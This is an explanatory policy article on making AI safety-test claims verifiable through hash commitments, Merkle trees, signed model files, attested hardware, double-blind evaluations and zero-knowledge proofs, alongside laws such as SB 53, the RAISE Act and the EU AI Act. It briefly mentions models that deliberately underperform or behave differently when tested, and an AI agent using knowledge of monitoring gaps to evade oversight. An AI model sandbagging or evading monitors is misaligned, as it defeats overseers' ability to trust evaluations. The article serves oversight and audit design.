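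Other evidence is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could serve as instructions, and a list of what a monitoring system misses would help anyone trying to evade it, including an AI agent. But secrecy also harms safety. Cotra notes that competing companies face social and legal obstacles to sharing details privately, and learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish.

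A company can withhold a passage and still commit itself to what the passage contains. Anthropic could print the hash of each redacted passage in the public report and have an outside service timestamp it. If a court or regulator later obtained the full text, it could confirm that nobody had changed it since the timestamp. A hash alone would not protect a short passage. If the hidden text were a number between 1.00 and 3.00, a rival could hash all 201 possibilities and find the match. The company would therefore add a long random number to each passage before hashing it, and reveal that number only along with the passage.

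### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the most powerful models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

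SB 53 lets companies redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. They don't have to keep the test logs behind the documents under this rule, or hash or timestamp anything. A regulator who asked for the unredacted text after four years would have to trust the company that it was the original.

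The same law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. A miscounted survey answer that the company corrects on request would probably fall under the exception. Proving that a company lied would usually take the original test records, which the law doesn't require companies to keep.

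New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law, and the changes appear to have removed this requirement. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

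Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could ask for the evidence behind a sentence in a report, as METR did when it asked for the survey answers. But the value of that evidence depends largely on when it was recorded. When drug inspectors arrived at a laboratory in Hyderabad in August, it was still filling in paperwork for March, and an AI company could likewise assemble its test logs in the weeks before an audit. Logs with outside timestamps from the day of each test would rule that out.

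The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep test records. Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most powerful models, they must also document their adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and record serious incidents. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not Meta, have committed to keeping their safety documentation for at least ten years.

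Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider under the AI Act for answering its requests with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rule covers incomplete answers, which matters because leaving out a bad result is easier than falsifying one. The Act doesn't require hashes, signatures or timestamps, and the documentation goes to officials, not the public.

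US securities law lets investors sue over material misstatements and omissions in the documents for a public offering. Anthropic's statement that it had met its acceleration threshold appeared in such a document, so investors may have a stronger claim than the general public if the statement turns out to be misleading.

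## Attested safety evaluations and the case for requiring them

An AI company that wants outsiders to check a safety claim has to publish more than a score. Suppose that a company reports a score of 31% for its new model on a test of hacking skills, and that its own policy calls for stronger safeguards at 40%. A provenance record for this claim would need at least six items:

| Item | In the hacking test | What could go wrong without it |
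|---|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the weight files, system prompt, safety filters and serving software | The score belongs to another version |
| Test set | Hash of the 50 tasks | The company drops tasks that the model solved |
| Settings | Time limit, tools, attempts per task | A short time limit makes the model look weak |
| Runs | All four planned runs, including any that crashed | The company reports only the lowest score |
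| Time | Outside timestamps on the plan and the results | The company writes the plan to fit the results |
| Tester | Certificate of the team or outside evaluator | Readers can't tell whether the company marked its own work |

The model is the hardest item to identify precisely. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model's public name can stay the same while the company changes its weights (the numbers that training produces), its prompts, its filters or the software that serves it. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name didn't change, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

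OpenAI returned a code with each answer, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 of these codes. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. Some of the changes may have been harmless, such as a move to other hardware. But an auditor who noted the code in March could not have used it in May to show that the tested system was still running.

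### A hash in July and an audit in November

Suppose the company plans four tests, of biology, hacking, AI research and deception, with four runs of each. On 1 June, before the first run, it publishes a timestamped hash of the plan, which lists all 16 runs. By 20 June it has 16 records, each with the six items above, the transcripts and the score.

If the company hashed all the records together, it would later have to show an auditor everything or nothing. Instead it adds a long random number to each record and hashes each record separately. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. Computer scientists call the result a Merkle tree. With invented and shortened hashes, the top of the tree might look like this:

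| Test | Hash for its four runs | Hash for the pair of tests | Hash for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61b7 | 7a15 | d531 |
| Hacking | e20c | 7a15 | d531 |
| AI research | 9fd4 | c88e | d531 |
| Deception | 03ae | c88e | d531 |

The company prints the hash d531 in its safety report on 1 July. In November an auditor asks to see the hacking test. The company hands over the four hacking records with their random numbers, and two other hashes, 61b7 and c88e. The auditor computes e20c from the records, combines it with 61b7 to get 7a15, and combines that with c88e to get d531. If the company had changed a single score since July, the last hash would not match the one in the report. The auditor learns nothing about the biology transcripts, which may contain dangerous instructions.

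The four hacking scores are 22%, 28%, 31% and 43%. Their average is 31%, as the company reported, but one run exceeded the 40% limit. The auditor can ask for the June plan, which shows whether the company chose to judge by the average before it knew the scores.

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, call a hash used in this way a commitment. It should be binding, so that the company can't open it to a different value, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing until it is opened. They suggest that companies publish commitments to facts about their models and open them when a regulator asks.

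The auditor should choose which records to open, because the company would choose flattering ones. Suppose the report lists all 16 scores and misstates two. An auditor who opens four records at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one error, and one who opens eight has a 77% chance.

The company also has to publish the hash as well as timestamp it. Otherwise it could timestamp several sets of records and later reveal whichever suited it, like the laboratory with ten versions of its notebook. Even a published hash doesn't show that the tests took place, because the company could invent all 16 records on 20 June and reveal them unchanged in November.

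### Signed model files

Model signing covers the first item in the record. A large model consists of many files, so a program hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list with the developer's key. This takes little time. A model with 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second needs a little over three minutes.

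Anyone who downloads an open model can recompute its hash and check that it is the one in the safety report. If the company keeps its model private, outsiders have nothing to hash and can't check the signed list against the files. The signature also covers only the model's bytes, so it doesn't show how the model behaves. A developer can sign a dangerous model, and the hash changes whether someone gives the model a small, harmless round of extra training or removes every safeguard.

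### Testing inside attested hardware

Attested hardware can show that a program ran, because the processor signs hashes of the program, its inputs and its output. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for using this hardware in safety tests when the company and the auditor don't trust each other.

The company encrypts its model and sends it to a protected machine, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring program. Neither can see what the other sent. The machine runs the test, calculates one overall score and publishes a signed statement in a public log that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Later, a user can send a question to another protected machine, which loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The machine signs its answer, and the signature shows that the answer came from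 the model with that score.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The Amazon machines they used offered this protection only on ordinary processors, not on graphics chips, and the model produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes, and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of that difference comes from the slower processors, while the protection itself roughly doubled the cost. They expect an overhead as small as fivefold on graphics chips that support protection.

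They also had to compress the model to fit it into the machine, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the fuller version. A safety score for the compressed version therefore describes a slightly different model from the fuller one. In the design, a protected machine can do the compression and sign hashes of both versions, which proves that one came from the other but not that they behave alike.

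### Google's trial with secret questions

Evaluators have their own reason to want protected machines. If a company sees the test questions, they may end up in its training data, by accident or on purpose, and its next model will score higher than it should. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models. An evaluator who sends questions to a company's ordinary service has to rely on a contract to keep them out of the training data. An evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the model, but companies guard their weights closely.

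In August 2026, Google announced a trial of a "double-blind" test in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it keeps private. The benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied questions that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions about harmful content in a local context.

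The test ran on a protected Nvidia graphics chip in Google's cloud, using software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. Each side could upload a mock model or mock questions, so that the other could write compatible code.
2. Both sides checked the signed report on the machine's software.
3. Each side uploaded its secrets and its code, and reviewed the other's code. Secret parts of the code could call only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out.
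4. Once both sides had approved, the machine ran the test and released the result to whoever they had agreed should get it.

Google couldn't meet the third condition. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the report about the machine. Attested hardware normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. They don't publish the scores, so the trial is evidence that two organisations will work this way but doesn't show whether Gemini is safe.

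Another gap in the design is that whoever starts the protected machine can also switch it off. If the company is the host, it could stop a run that was going badly and start again, so the record should include stopped runs.

The trial was still a large step up from one in 2024, in which OpenMined, the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of data. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of protected graphics chips below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not from their trial. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacles.

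### Proving a score without showing the model

Attestation requires trust in a chip maker, whereas a zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a safety test, the statement could be that the model matching a published hash gave these answers to these questions.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers. Take a table A with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a table B with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Suppose that the company claims their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check this, an examiner picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies:

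- B by (1, 2), which gives (17, 23)
- A by (17, 23), which gives (63, 143)
- the claimed product by (1, 2), which also gives (63, 143)

If the company had written 23 instead of 22, the last step would give 65 instead of 63. A false claim passes the check only if the random numbers happen to cancel out the error, and the chance of that is at most one in a billion when each number is drawn from a billion possibilities. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

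Proof systems for AI use more elaborate versions of this check, some of which also hide the tables. The random numbers usually come from a hash of the company's commitments, so the company can't pick convenient ones.

Producing the proof is much more work than checking it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were the first to build a general system for proving test scores this way. They needed 2,781 seconds to prove one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters. Checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. Much larger models have since become feasible:

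| System | Largest model tested | Measured cost | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one output | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT*, October 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token text, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights | Yes |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage | Yes |
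| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to a safety test, since it proves that a hidden model reaches a stated score on a given text. Anthropic released FlashProve, a program that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a reply came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The model in the table is Llama 4 Maverick, whose leaderboard score came from a different version. A proof of this kind would have exposed the switch if the leaderboard's operators had asked for one.

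*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That would be too high to prove every chatbot conversation, but not to prove a test. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) estimates a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proving 500 test answers of that length would cost about $32. However, Solberg's proofs gradually leak the model's weights, so they suit open models, which anyone with enough hardware can already test directly.

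Length is a harder limit for private models. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely next token after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An agent that spends hours trying to break into a computer reads and writes far more than that.

The proofs also apply to a modified model. Graphics chips round numbers in ways that depend on the order of operations, and a proof needs exact arithmetic, so both FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the company does not run this version. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the usual model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If those differences were independent, only about 3% of 50-token answers would match exactly at the lower rate. Answers can differ in wording and still get the same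 score, and Solberg's own versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 points of the originals on a knowledge test. Nobody has shown the same for tests of dangerous abilities, so a company would have to run some of those tests on both versions.

Faster methods check only samples of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

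### The case for a requirement

At present, companies use these methods only in trials. The first argument for making some of them compulsory is that a safety test may cover a different version of a model from the one released. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a safety claim is of little use to later readers unless they can establish which system it described. An auditor who approves a model before release may be unable to tell whether the public version is the same. A hash in the record would settle this for an open model, or for a private one that runs in attested hardware. Schnabl and colleagues say their system would also catch honest mistakes, such as mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version.

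Selective reporting is harder to hide if a company has to commit to a plan that counts every run, and anyone who opens a record can see whether it was edited later. Companies often cite secrecy as their reason for publishing little. Commitments and protected machines weaken that excuse, because they let a company prove much about a test without publishing the model's weights or the questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". More concretely, Balan and colleagues suggest building proofs into regulatory standards and letting authorities, such as those that enforce the EU's AI Act, check them.

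Supporters can also point to drug makers, which have had to keep audit trails for decades. This precedent supports requiring records more than it supports requiring cryptography, which US drug rules hardly require. Those rules also depend on inspectors, and no AI regulator in the United States has inspectors of that kind. Without them, tamper-evident records are more valuable for AI companies, but nobody has the job of checking them.

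### Objections and replies

Many of the sharpest objections come from people who build these systems and are warning about what the systems prove, not arguing against a rule.

A signed test may not measure danger. A company could produce a valid attestation for a hacking test so easy that it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. South and colleagues write that "a verifiable evaluation attestation is only as useful as the evaluation itself". A position paper from May 2026 makes a more sweeping claim in its title, *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*.

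Supporters can reply that critics need to know exactly what a company tested before they can show that the test was poor. This reply works less well for double-blind tests than for public ones, because readers can't see the questions and have to trust the evaluator's judgement of them. An evaluator could release questions after retiring them, and readers could check them against the hash to confirm that they were the ones used.

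**A model may behave differently when tested.** Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately do badly in evaluations. Secret questions stop a company from training on the test, but they don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Proving that the tested and released files are identical doesn't help either, since the same model can behave differently in testing and after release. The best reply is that if researchers find a better way to detect such behaviour in 2028, they can apply it to committed transcripts from 2026 and know that nobody has altered them.

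**Companies choose which results to sign.** A company could rehearse the hacking test twenty times on ordinary computers, adjust the system prompt until the score fell below 40%, and then make four attested runs. The plan, the model and the scores would all be genuine. If an outside evaluator holds the questions and sends them only to a protected machine, the company can't rehearse on those questions, but it can still practise on similar ones or decline the test. A law could address refusals by listing the tests a company must take, though somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

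**A formal proof may make weak evidence look stronger than it is.** *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves an AI agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter. The paper warns that a malicious developer could trick the filter and still show users a valid proof. Song's system, at its default settings, accepts a response even if the company skipped just under half of the computation, because Song designed it to catch large substitutions. Song states this openly, but a user who sees only the word "verified" would assume the check is much stricter.

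Readers made the same mistake with Nikon's signed photographs, and better mathematics would not have prevented it. A rule could require every proof to come with a plain statement of what it covers, such as "This version of the model scored 31% on these 50 tasks in four runs on 18 June." It could also forbid companies from describing a model as "verified safe" because of such a proof.

### The cost to small developers

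Computing costs are the smaller part of the problem. A test that uses 10 million tokens would cost about $12 on the graphics chip that Schnabl and colleagues used for comparison and about $580 on their protected machine, or $60 if the overhead falls to fivefold. Even $580 is small compared with the cost of training a model.

The lawyers and engineers cost more. Google's trial needed staff from several organisations to negotiate agreements and review code, and a company of ten people may have nobody to spare. But small developers often run their models on open-source software, so an auditor could inspect all of it, which AVERI could not do with Google's. A provenance rule could also use the same revenue threshold as the laws in California and New York.

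A rule could also start by requiring developers to hash and timestamp their test plans and results, which costs almost nothing and needs no special hardware. It could then require attested runs only for the few tests on which a company bases its decision to release a model. Such a rule would leave out small developers whose models are dangerous despite their size, as present laws do.

### Letting auditors in

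The main alternative is to give outside auditors direct access, as Anthropic did with METR. These auditors can follow up on something unexpected, whereas an attested test covers only what both sides agreed on in advance.

| Question | Attested test | Auditor with access |
|---|---|---|
| Did this model get this score? | Anyone can check | Readers trust the auditor |
| Did the company leave out other runs? | Only if a log covers them | Perhaps, if the auditor can see the company's systems |
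| Does the test measure danger? | No answer | The auditor can judge it and try other tests |
| Is the company's survey of its staff sound? | No answer | The auditor can read the responses |
| Can the company learn the secret questions? | Not if the hardware and its software are sound | Yes, if the auditor uses the company's ordinary systems |

The survey matters because much of the evidence in recent risk reports did not come from running a model on a test. Hardware attestation cannot show whether 16 employees gave their honest opinions, so that kind of evidence can be checked only through access.

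Letting evaluators in doesn't by itself make their results useful, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Companies can also redact what auditors write, and the public then has to trust both the company and the auditor. Trask and colleagues note that evaluators rarely get copies of the most advanced models, although some tests, such as those that examine a model's internal activity, need the weights. A protected machine might let outsiders run those tests without taking a copy, if the company approved their code.

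Interest in combining the approaches is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's weights or computers. Topics included protected hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and repeating the computation.

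In the example of the 16 runs, an auditor working on site at the company could compare the committed records with the list of jobs that ran on its computers in June, and might find a seventeenth run. Nobody could find that run from d531 alone, but the auditor would still need d531 to rule out that the company had altered its records before November.
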